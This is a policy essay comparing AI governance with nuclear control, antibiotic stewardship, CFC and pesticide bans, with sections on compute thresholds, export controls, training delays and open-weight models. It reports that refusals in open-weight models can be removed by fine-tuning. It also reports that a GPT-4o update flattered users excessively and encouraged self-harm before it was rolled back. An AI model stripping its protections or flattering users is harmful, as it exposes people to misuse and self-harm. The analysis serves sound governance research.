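# Governing Hazards Spread Across Millions of Users: Lessons from Nuclear Control and Antibiotic Rules for AI Models

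## Hazards held by a few and hazards spread among many

Governments, companies and professions control dangerous technologies with measures such as licences, inspections, prescriptions and taxes. Which measures work depends a good deal on how many people have the technology. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials used in nuclear weapons, are kept in a limited number of facilities that inspectors can visit. Antibiotics reach patients and farm animals in every country, and the main danger they create comes from their combined use. Artificial intelligence (AI) resembles both cases, because a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models, while more than a billion people use AI.

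A lever is any means by which a government, company or profession changes what users do or the effects of their actions. Nuclear control and antibiotic regulation have each developed a range of levers since the 1940s. Whether a lever would work for AI depends first on the kind of hazard it must address.

A concentrated hazard is one that can arise only from a few identifiable sites or organisations, while a diffuse hazard arises from the separate acts of very many users. The two differ in five ways.

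| Feature | Concentrated hazard | Diffuse hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few, with names and addresses | Very many, mostly anonymous |
| Harm per actor | Very large | Usually tiny |
| Visibility of the act | Hard to hide | Looks like ordinary use |
| Who bears the cost | Others, but the actor too | Mostly others |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Often, if someone catches it early | Slowly, and perhaps only in part |

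Nuclear weapons are the standard case of a concentrated hazard. Dozens of states could build or acquire them, but only ten have done so, according to Vermeer (2024) in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Physics explains much of this. As Afina and Lewis (2023) explain in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a bomb needs special materials, such as plutonium or uranium enriched to above 90 per cent, and their measurable signatures allow inspectors to detect minute traces. The material is a chokepoint, meaning a stage in a product's supply that nearly all of it must pass through and that few actors control. A state that fires a nuclear weapon also risks being struck by one in return. Some of the danger is reversible, since South Africa dismantled its arsenal. But Vermeer notes that when the protection of nuclear secrets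 failed, the failure was permanent, and that efforts to stop the spread of weapons came to focus on physical things.

### How antibiotic use breeds resistance

Antibiotics differ from nuclear weapons on every row of the table because of how resistance develops. Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of microbes to survive drugs that used to kill them; antibiotic resistance is the bacterial case. In a large population of bacteria, some cells may happen to carry a trait that protects them from a drug. The drug kills the rest, and the survivors multiply into the space left behind. *Canary in the Coal Mine*, an article on the family of bacteria that includes the cause of gonorrhoea, treats this process as the simple explanation for why resistance has emerged to every new gonorrhoea drug within a few years or decades of its first recommendation.

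Most of this selection acts on bacteria that are causing no illness when the antibiotic reaches them. Researchers call this bystander selection, and it happens because a swallowed antibiotic spreads through the body. *Potential impact of outpatient stewardship interventions on antibiotic exposures* summarises research which found that, for eight of nine potential pathogens, more than 80 per cent of exposure to common antibiotics outside hospital occurs while a person is carrying them without symptoms. The share is higher still among young children in poor countries, where *Frequency of bystander exposure to antibiotics for enteropathogenic bacteria among young children* found that almost all exposure of disease-causing gut bacteria came when the child was not ill from them, most often because the child was taking the drug for a respiratory infection.

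Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria even when they are prescribed correctly, though misuse is easier to object to. By various estimates, 23 to 40 per cent of US outpatient antibiotic prescriptions may be inappropriate. Cutting those would help, but the rest would still add to resistance.

Patients have little reason to limit their use of antibiotics. Economists call a harm that falls on people who did not choose it an externality, and antibiotic resistance fits the definition. It also fits the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 "tragedy of the commons", which *Do We Need to Put Society First?* applies to these drugs. A herdsman who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps the whole benefit, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. With antibiotics, the shared resource is the drugs' effectiveness. Each patient gains a lot from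 a course of treatment and does negligible damage to that resource.

Michaelidis, Fine and colleagues (2016) estimated that damage in dollars in *The hidden societal cost of antibiotic resistance per antibiotic prescribed*. They divided the yearly American cost of resistance among the prescriptions that contribute to it and got $13 per outpatient prescription, in 2013 dollars, compared with an average price of about $20 for the drug itself. Across 263 million prescriptions a year, that comes to $3.4 billion. These figures give only an order of magnitude, because the estimate per prescription ranged from $3 to $95 and the method assumes that every prescription does equal harm.

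The patient also bears some of the risk. Morley, Woods and Read (2019) point out in *Bystander Selection for Antimicrobial Resistance* that the bystander bacteria in a patient's own body are a source of later infections, so today's treatment can make the same person's next illness harder to cure. But nobody has measured that risk well, and a patient with a fever is unlikely to weigh it.

The standard estimate of the death toll comes from Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, which gives two figures for 2021. It estimates that 1.14 million people would not have died if their resistant infections had been treatable, and that 4.71 million would not have died if they had not had those infections at all. The larger figure includes the smaller one, though The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at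 risk, WHO warns* (2026) presents the 4.7 million as additional deaths. Naghavi and colleagues forecast that deaths on the narrower count will reach 1.91 million in 2050, and the World Health Organization (WHO) expects some 39 million deaths between now and then.

These figures are modelled, including those for countries that have no data of their own, and may be too low in places. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026) reports on a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries. The study attributed a much larger share of deaths among patients with severe infections to resistance than earlier population-wide models had.

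### Cumulative harm and the single catastrophe

Antibiotic resistance is a cumulative harm, the sum of many small contributions. Some technologies also allow a single-user catastrophe, a very large harm that one user among millions could cause alone. A control measure that works well against one kind of harm can do almost nothing against the other.

If 1,000 people misuse a product and each does $100 of damage, the total is $100,000. A measure that stops 600 of them reduces the damage to $40,000. Misuse and harm both fall by 60 per cent, which a government could reasonably call a success.

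Now suppose that each of the 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. Each person then has a 0.99 chance of not causing one, and the chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is over 99.9 per cent. If the measure stops 600 people, the chance of at least one catastrophe from the remaining 400 is still about 98 per cent. To bring it below 10 per cent, the measure would have to stop 990 of the 1,000.

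The expected number of catastrophes falls in proportion, from ten to four. That is a gain if a society can recover from each one, but the measure achieves very little if even a single catastrophe is intolerable.

The result depends on the number of users multiplied by the chance per user, as the following cases show.

| Users | Chance per user | Chance of at least one catastrophe | After stopping 60% of users |
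|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 98% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% | about 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | about 98% |

Partial measures again reduce risk in proportion to the number of people they stop when there are few users and each has only a remote chance of causing harm, but a remote chance is not reassuring across a million users. The calculation also overstates the measure's benefit because it assumes that the 600 people stopped are a random sample. In practice, a rule tends to stop careless and half-hearted people first, so determined people are over-represented among the 400 who remain.

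Real cumulative harm is also less tidy than the example. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, compared drug use and resistance across 114 countries. They estimated that 10 per cent less antibiotic use would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths a year from resistance, only about 3 per cent of the 1.14 million such deaths in 2021. Comparisons between countries cannot prove what would happen if one country cut its use. Past reductions in use have had variable effects on resistance, which does not simply reverse when people take fewer drugs.

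### Closed and open-weight models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train one, a developer starts with arbitrary weights, runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and has computers adjust the weights a little each time to improve its predictions. Further training shapes how the model answers people and which requests it refuses. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power and expertise, but anyone with the finished weights and adequate hardware can run the model without repeating that work.

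The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model through the developer's or a partner's servers. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months.

Whether a developer keeps a model closed or releases its weights determines what it can do after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show the difference. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people download it more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have taken down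 its own copy, but it could not have reliably stopped people from using or sharing copies they had already downloaded.

The operator of a closed model can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, whereas an open-weight model on a private computer sends nothing back to its developer. Its model protections, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring intended to prevent misuse, are also much weaker. A user can leave a filter switched off because it is a separate program. Refusals are part of the weights, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training on chosen examples. People have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with the protections trained out. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any such protection, so developers can at most make removal onerous. They also count openness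 as a benefit, because outside researchers can take a model apart to study it. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent groups do safety research on a system close to the frontier.

On the five features, AI differs between training and use. A few identifiable companies train the most capable models, but use is spread among many people. A closed model still has a chokepoint during use because every request passes through a server, where the operator can see an act that looks private to the user. Releasing the weights permanently removes that chokepoint. The GPT-4o episode also has no close counterpart in medicine or nuclear control, because one company's decision changed what a vast number of people received at the same moment, and a second decision corrected it.

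AI can cause both kinds of harm. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Every instance is grave, and the total harm grows with the number of people who make it, so a measure that stops half of them does a great deal of good. Developers of closed models have also reported that their systems are approaching critical risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which severe harm becomes a serious possibility. Stopping half of the attempts to cause that kind of harm may not be enough, because a single success could be catastrophic.

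### The dispute over analogies

Proposals for governing AI have drawn heavily on the nuclear precedent. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that AI governance could learn from the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, as Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some examine the early atomic age, when scientists foresaw the bomb and tried to prevent it. Others deal with rivalry between states, with international agencies and treaties, or with domestic safety rules for nuclear power stations.

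Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study technology and security policy, think much of this effort is misdirected. Their essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas the most consequential use of nuclear fission is a weapon. Second, they see the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. A group of states can keep plutonium from everyone else, but AI has no input they can control this way. Computer chips come closest, but people smuggle them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, the value of AI rises by degrees, while even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms the position of the state that owns it.

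The point about inputs is the strongest argument against copying nuclear control in full, but it applies more to open-weight models than to closed ones. A company can withhold the weights of a closed model for as long as it can prevent their theft. The argument from strategic value concerns competition between states and has little bearing on what a single malicious user could do.

The developers' own reports about risk thresholds make some of the critics' other arguments harder to defend. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and in mid-2025 Horowitz and Kahn still thought it uncertain whether AI could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction.

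Hatz does not deny the differences, but replies that most of the works she reviewed use the analogy in ways that do not need a close match. Theories of deterrence and arms races supply precise terms for describing rivalry over AI, including how it differs from nuclear rivalry. Past failures serve as warnings. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Bold proposals for AI are also easier to raise because statesmen once seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history but a weaker defence of any particular policy, because a precedent can sharpen a debate without providing evidence that the measure would work again.

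Röhrlich disputes many critics' premise that nuclear technology, unlike AI, came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose from disagreement about where that line lay. States drew it through years of political and technical bargaining, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most secure. She also doubts the familiar account that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded the world's leaders to act, since it took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority. If she is right, the lack of a clear line or a ready consensus on AI is a poor reason to give up on controlling it.

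Vermeer matches the form of governance to the kind of AI. A system that poses grave risks, costs a great deal to build and depends on physical equipment that governments can track might suit a regime like the nuclear one. A system that poses great risks but is easy to obtain looks more like genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on their own limits in the 1970s. The US government tried to restrict the spread of encryption software and failed, so he advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. Nuclear control was possible because it could target physical material, and the same methods will work for AI only if AI also depends on something physical that governments can track.

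Vermeer's four precedents do not include antibiotics, although both pairs of critics recommend the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, as a better model for AI than the IAEA. Stewart (2023) directly compares AI with antibiotics in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned at the end of his 1945 Nobel lecture of a day when anyone could buy the drug in a shop. Then, he said, "the ignorant man may easily underdose himself" and make his microbes resistant.

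Researchers had already seen resistant infections during clinical trials in 1942. Fleming added a prediction about how people would behave. At the time, doctors gave most penicillin by injection in hospitals, and one physician argued in 1944 that this made widespread resistance unlikely. Fleming expected the public to demand a form they could swallow, which arrived in 1951. Meanwhile, manufacturers were putting penicillin into lozenges, toothpaste and lipstick. By the late 1960s, more than 80 per cent of infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound and blood infections, were resistant to it, both in hospitals and outside them. Fleming's account of the cause was incomplete, because proper doses also select for resistance in bacteria other than those being treated. *The uncertain role of substandard and falsified medicines* describes an upside-down U-shaped relationship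 between dose and resistance, in which a drug with almost no active ingredient may do less to breed resistance than a moderately weak one.

The warning had some effect. Britain restricted sales of penicillin in 1947 after consulting Fleming and other experts. But interest in resistance fell during the 1950s, when new antibiotics were arriving so quickly that the problem seemed manageable. It recovered only as discoveries slowed in the late 1960s.

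Stewart sees limits to the comparison between antibiotic resistance and AI. Scientists in the 1940s could watch resistance develop in a dish and largely agreed that it was real, whereas 18 per cent of machine-learning experts in a 2022 survey thought that the problem of aligning AI with human intentions was unreal or unimportant. Resistance also built up over decades, which left time to correct mistakes. But Stewart had superhuman AI in mind, and the parallel is closer for everyday harms, where large numbers of people each do something that seems harmless or useful to them. Such misuse of antibiotics remains common. Stewart cites an estimate by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, made more than seventy years after Fleming's lecture, that close to half of the country's outpatient antibiotic use is unnecessary or incorrect.

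## Limiting a scarce input before it reaches users

A government that cannot supervise millions of users may still be able to limit what reaches them. If a dangerous product needs an ingredient that only a few factories make, officials can monitor those factories instead of the users. Nuclear control relies on this approach, and governments have also used it for widely dispersed hazards such as aerosol sprays and farm pesticides. For AI, the closest equivalent is computing power ("compute"), which comes from specialised chips.

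### Fissile material and the equipment to make it

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split and release neutrons that split further atoms in a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain such a reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants separate the two by their slight difference in mass. A modern plant spins uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 a little. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent.

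Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. The fuel is so radioactive that workers must do this by remote control behind heavy shielding.

Few organisations can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Four companies supply nearly all the world's commercial enrichment: Russia's Rosatom, France's Orano, China's CNNC, and the British, Dutch and German venture Urenco. Only a handful of countries reprocess fuel, and even rich ones find it difficult. Japan began building a large plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and by 2024 had postponed its completion more than 25 times.

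Supplier states also control the equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has grown to 48 governments. Its "trigger list" covers equipment designed for nuclear use, such as centrifuges, which members export only if the buyer accepts international inspection. In 1992, after inspectors found how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for a secret weapons programme, the group added a list of dual-use goods, including special steels and vacuum pumps, that exporters need a licence to sell.

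Smugglers have evaded nuclear export controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It ordered some components from a workshop in Malaysia, which was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The designs were easy to copy, but to enrich uranium a buyer still had to obtain thousands of precise parts and run the centrifuges for years, which gave intelligence agencies time to notice. In 2003 officials seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, and Libya gave up its programme that year.

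### Diffuse hazards with a narrow source

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once in refrigerators, foams and spray cans all over the world. They drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. A single spray can made no measurable difference, and no government could have policed them all. But the chemicals came from large plants owned by a limited number of companies, and DuPont, an American firm, made about a quarter of the world's supply.

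The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the production and trade of chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. It defines a country's consumption of a chemical as production plus imports minus exports, so officials can enforce a national limit without information about individual users. The original target was to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Governments tightened it as replacements appeared. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. The world has now phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the protocol controlled. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

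Substitutes made the ban on CFC production tolerable. DuPont and its competitors could sell other refrigerants, and the parties exempted asthma inhalers until manufacturers had redesigned them. Some of the new chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut them back. Some producers also cheated. Monitoring stations detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC after 2012, and researchers traced roughly half of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again by 2019, after the Chinese authorities acted. The ban did not cover CFCs already inside old refrigerators and foam, which continue to leak.

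Sri Lanka used the same approach to reduce suicides. Its suicide rate rose to 47 per 100,000 people in 1995, among the highest in the world, and many of the deaths involved pesticides that farming families kept at home. Many suicide attempts are impulsive, so survival can depend on how toxic the nearest product is. Sri Lanka imports its pesticides, so a single regulator could take a product off the market by refusing to register it. The government banned the most toxic class for routine use in 1995 and the insecticide endosulfan in 1998.

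The suicide rate had halved by 2005. Researchers led by David Gunnell of the University of Bristol counted nearly 20,000 fewer suicides in the decade after 1995 than in the decade before, and found that trends in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war did not match the fall. Between 2008 and 2011 the government withdrew three more pesticides. From 2011 to 2015 the rate of suicide by pesticide fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while the rate by all other means barely changed, from 9.9 to 10.1. This is good evidence that most people did not switch to another method.

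The bans worked by making poisoning less deadly. Hospital admissions for poisoning doubled between 1986 and 2000, but a smaller share of patients died. Agricultural researchers found no clear loss of crop yields after the bans, because farmers had other products to use. One of these, endosulfan, replaced the pesticides banned in 1995, and recorded deaths from it rose from one in 1994 to 50 in 1998. Within three years of endosulfan's own ban, they fell to three.

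In both cases the harm is cumulative, so partial success helps. A factory that makes CFCs illegally for a few years slightly delays the recovery of the ozone layer, but a similar lapse with plutonium could give someone a bomb. The IAEA considers 8 kilograms of plutonium enough that it cannot rule out a weapon, so its inspectors account for the material closely.

### Why governments do not ration antibiotics at the factory

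Antibiotic production is also concentrated. Factories in China and India make most of the active ingredients, and in 2016 an explosion at one Chinese plant caused a worldwide shortage of piperacillin-tazobactam, a combination hospitals rely on for severe infections. In principle, governments could agree on a production limit and lower it each year, as they did with CFCs.

There is good reason not to cap antibiotic production. A child with pneumonia may need the same drug that another patient takes needlessly for a cold, and a manufacturer cannot tell which dose will go where. A cap would raise prices, and buyers with money would go on using antibiotics for colds and livestock while poorer patients went without. People already die because they lack access to antibiotics. Ramanan Laxminarayan and colleagues estimated in 2016 that universal access would prevent about 445,000 deaths a year from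 pneumonia among children under five.

Shortages also shift selection for resistance to other antibiotics without necessarily reducing it. A doctor who cannot get one antibiotic usually prescribes another, which may act on more kinds of bacteria and so breed resistance in more of them. During the piperacillin-tazobactam shortage, many American hospitals switched to other broad-spectrum drugs. Governments therefore apply their rules later, when somebody decides whether a particular patient should have the drug.

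### Four conditions

Limiting a scarce input works under four conditions. The input must have few suppliers. Users must not be able to switch easily to something equally dangerous. They must not be able to copy the product, because copying makes every user a supplier. Society must be able to bear the loss of beneficial use, which is much easier when a safer replacement exists.

| Input | Few suppliers? | Can users switch to another dangerous product? | Can users copy it? | Is the lost benefit tolerable? |
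|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium | Yes | No | No | Yes, since most reactors do not need them |
| CFCs | Yes | Only to a lesser hazard | No | Yes, once replacements existed |
| Highly hazardous pesticides | Yes, through importers | Sometimes, until a further ban | No | Yes |
| Antibiotics | Fairly few | Yes, to other antibiotics | No | No |
| Chips for training AI | Very few | Partly, through better algorithms | No | Disputed |
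| Weights of a released AI model | At first | Yes, to other released models | Yes, at almost no cost | Disputed |

The last two rows explain most of the disagreement about whether limiting a scarce input suits AI. Chips come close to meeting the conditions, but downloaded weights clearly fail them.

### Chips and large training runs

The supply of AI chips is at least as concentrated as uranium enrichment. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it has since tightened some rules and relaxed others. As a result, computing power is unevenly distributed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites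 an estimate that the United States hosts 75 per cent of the world's capacity.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to keep this advantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills in Congress that Amodei supports for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to include a way to check their location.

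Such a check would address a real weakness. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chips are harder to track than plutonium because factories make millions of them for ordinary commerce and they emit nothing that a border detector could pick up. People can also use a chip without having it, by renting time on a computer in another country.

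As Horowitz and Kahn pointed out, better algorithms also reduce the need for chips, which is a more serious problem than smuggling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models from different years on a single scale of capability and used it to estimate that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶/6ᵗ after *t* years, with the requirement halving roughly every four and a half months.

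The table below shows the effect in chips and dollars. The assumed chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the level of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, runs at 40 per cent of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour.

| Time | Operations needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10²⁶ | about 29,000 | about $140 million |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 4,800 | about $23 million |
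| Two years later | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 800 | about $4 million |

A cluster of 29,000 chips is a large industrial site with its own power supply, but 800 chips fit in part of an ordinary data centre, and many companies and universities could pay for them. By contrast, weapons-grade uranium still needs as much enrichment as it did in 1945, although centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper.

Lawmakers have nonetheless used the size of a training run to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose a systemic risk. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations will fall below the European threshold after about fifteen months.

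California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below it. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He adds that outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses to train its models, so a regulator relying on public estimates would have been wrong too.

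Within a day, a forum user argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the disclosure undermines proposals for international arms-control agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since unmonitored clusters might already be big enough to matter. Another user replied that "most" still allows for the largest Claude models to have exceeded 10²⁶. That correction is fair, but the threshold would still cover only the largest models.

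The table may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique saves about 10 per cent at a small scale and makes training four times as efficient at a large one. A developer with 800 chips would not get the full benefit of methods that a laboratory had developed on 29,000. Companies also keep some of their methods secret. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. A country with few chips will probably discover fewer improvements, so export controls can slow progress even if they cannot keep a particular capability out of reach for long.

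### Proposals to block or delay training

Governments could also act directly on the few companies that train the most capable models. Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes legislation that would let the US government block a model's release, training or internal use if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a defined administrative process. The essay also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen this period.

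The waiting period addresses a feedback loop in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a reactor to keep the chain reaction under control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had already delayed some of its training.

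The first attempts to model these measures suggest that they would gain little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates how much they would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
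|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

By the same modelling, a six-week delay to one pretraining run, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence, at 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day one. The delay is limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

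These results are less independent than they look, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI would speed up research. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All the estimates have wide ranges, but they fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing could provide.

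Lifland would go much further. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because he does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent systems safe. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. They disagree about the fourth condition, the loss that society can bear. A wait of two or three months would do little harm to patients and businesses. An open-ended pause would postpone all the benefits of stronger models and might let a rival that did not stop take the lead.

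Another difficulty is deciding what to limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that laboratories agree limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The test conditions varied, so the exact gaps mean little. But a developer who reaches a limit on pretraining can clearly still improve its models through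 reinforcement learning, much as Sri Lankan farmers switched to endosulfan.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's compute that it spends on making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and just over half of all compute serves customers. This avoids guessing how dangerous a model will be before anyone has trained it, and it preserves most of the benefit to existing users. However, auditors would have to tell capabilities research from other work. Dean and Larsen concede that basic company logs would not withstand determined cheating, but they think further checks could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

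The power to block a model matters most when a developer intends to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Officials therefore have to judge the risks correctly before release, and Lifland expects people to dispute their judgements because the science of assessing AI risks is still poor. An American law would also not bind developers in other countries, and Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

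### How far open-weight models trail

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that cyber capabilities reach open-weight models four to seven months after they appear in closed ones. Through most of 2025, the delay was six to ten months.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also runs longer exercises in simulated networks. In one, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the longer exercises less weight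 because there are few of them and the simulated companies have no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true delay may be a little shorter.

Other measurements show similar delays. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a delay of six to seven months on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. For general capability, Epoch AI estimates that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026.

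In July AISI could not tell whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made that spring, but they soon did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model whose weights came out in November performs about as well on new exercises as a closed model from June. The delay between closed and open-weight models has broadly held, while the abilities available to anyone have risen.

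These delays are shorter than an advantage in chips should produce. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms would need about fifteen months to catch up. A delay of four to seven months corresponds to between a third and a little over half of the leader's compute. Developers of open-weight models may have more chips than the export controls imply, or may be learning from the leaders, for example by training on the outputs of closed models.

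The value of a few months depends on how people use them. AISI describes the interval as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. A software company that issues fixes every week can do a lot in five months, but a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated for years can't, nor can a government that needs to build up vaccine stocks.

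When harm is cumulative, a delay has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose a new ability leads to $1.2 billion of fraud a year once anyone can download it. A five-month delay then avoids $500 million of losses, and delaying the next new ability brings a similar saving. For a catastrophe that a single user could cause, the same delay only postpones the danger unless someone uses the time to build a defence. By comparison, the nuclear regime has held most states back for decades, and CFC production has largely stopped for good.

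### The hardware needed to run a model

A person who downloads a model's weights also needs enough memory to run it. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes 500 gigabytes. The best graphics cards for home computers hold about 32 gigabytes, so an owner would need sixteen of them just to load it. Most private users still can't run the largest open-weight models on their own hardware, although Hedlin points out that others are small enough for a personal device. Better training methods also let smaller models do what only large ones could do before, so memory limits users less over time.

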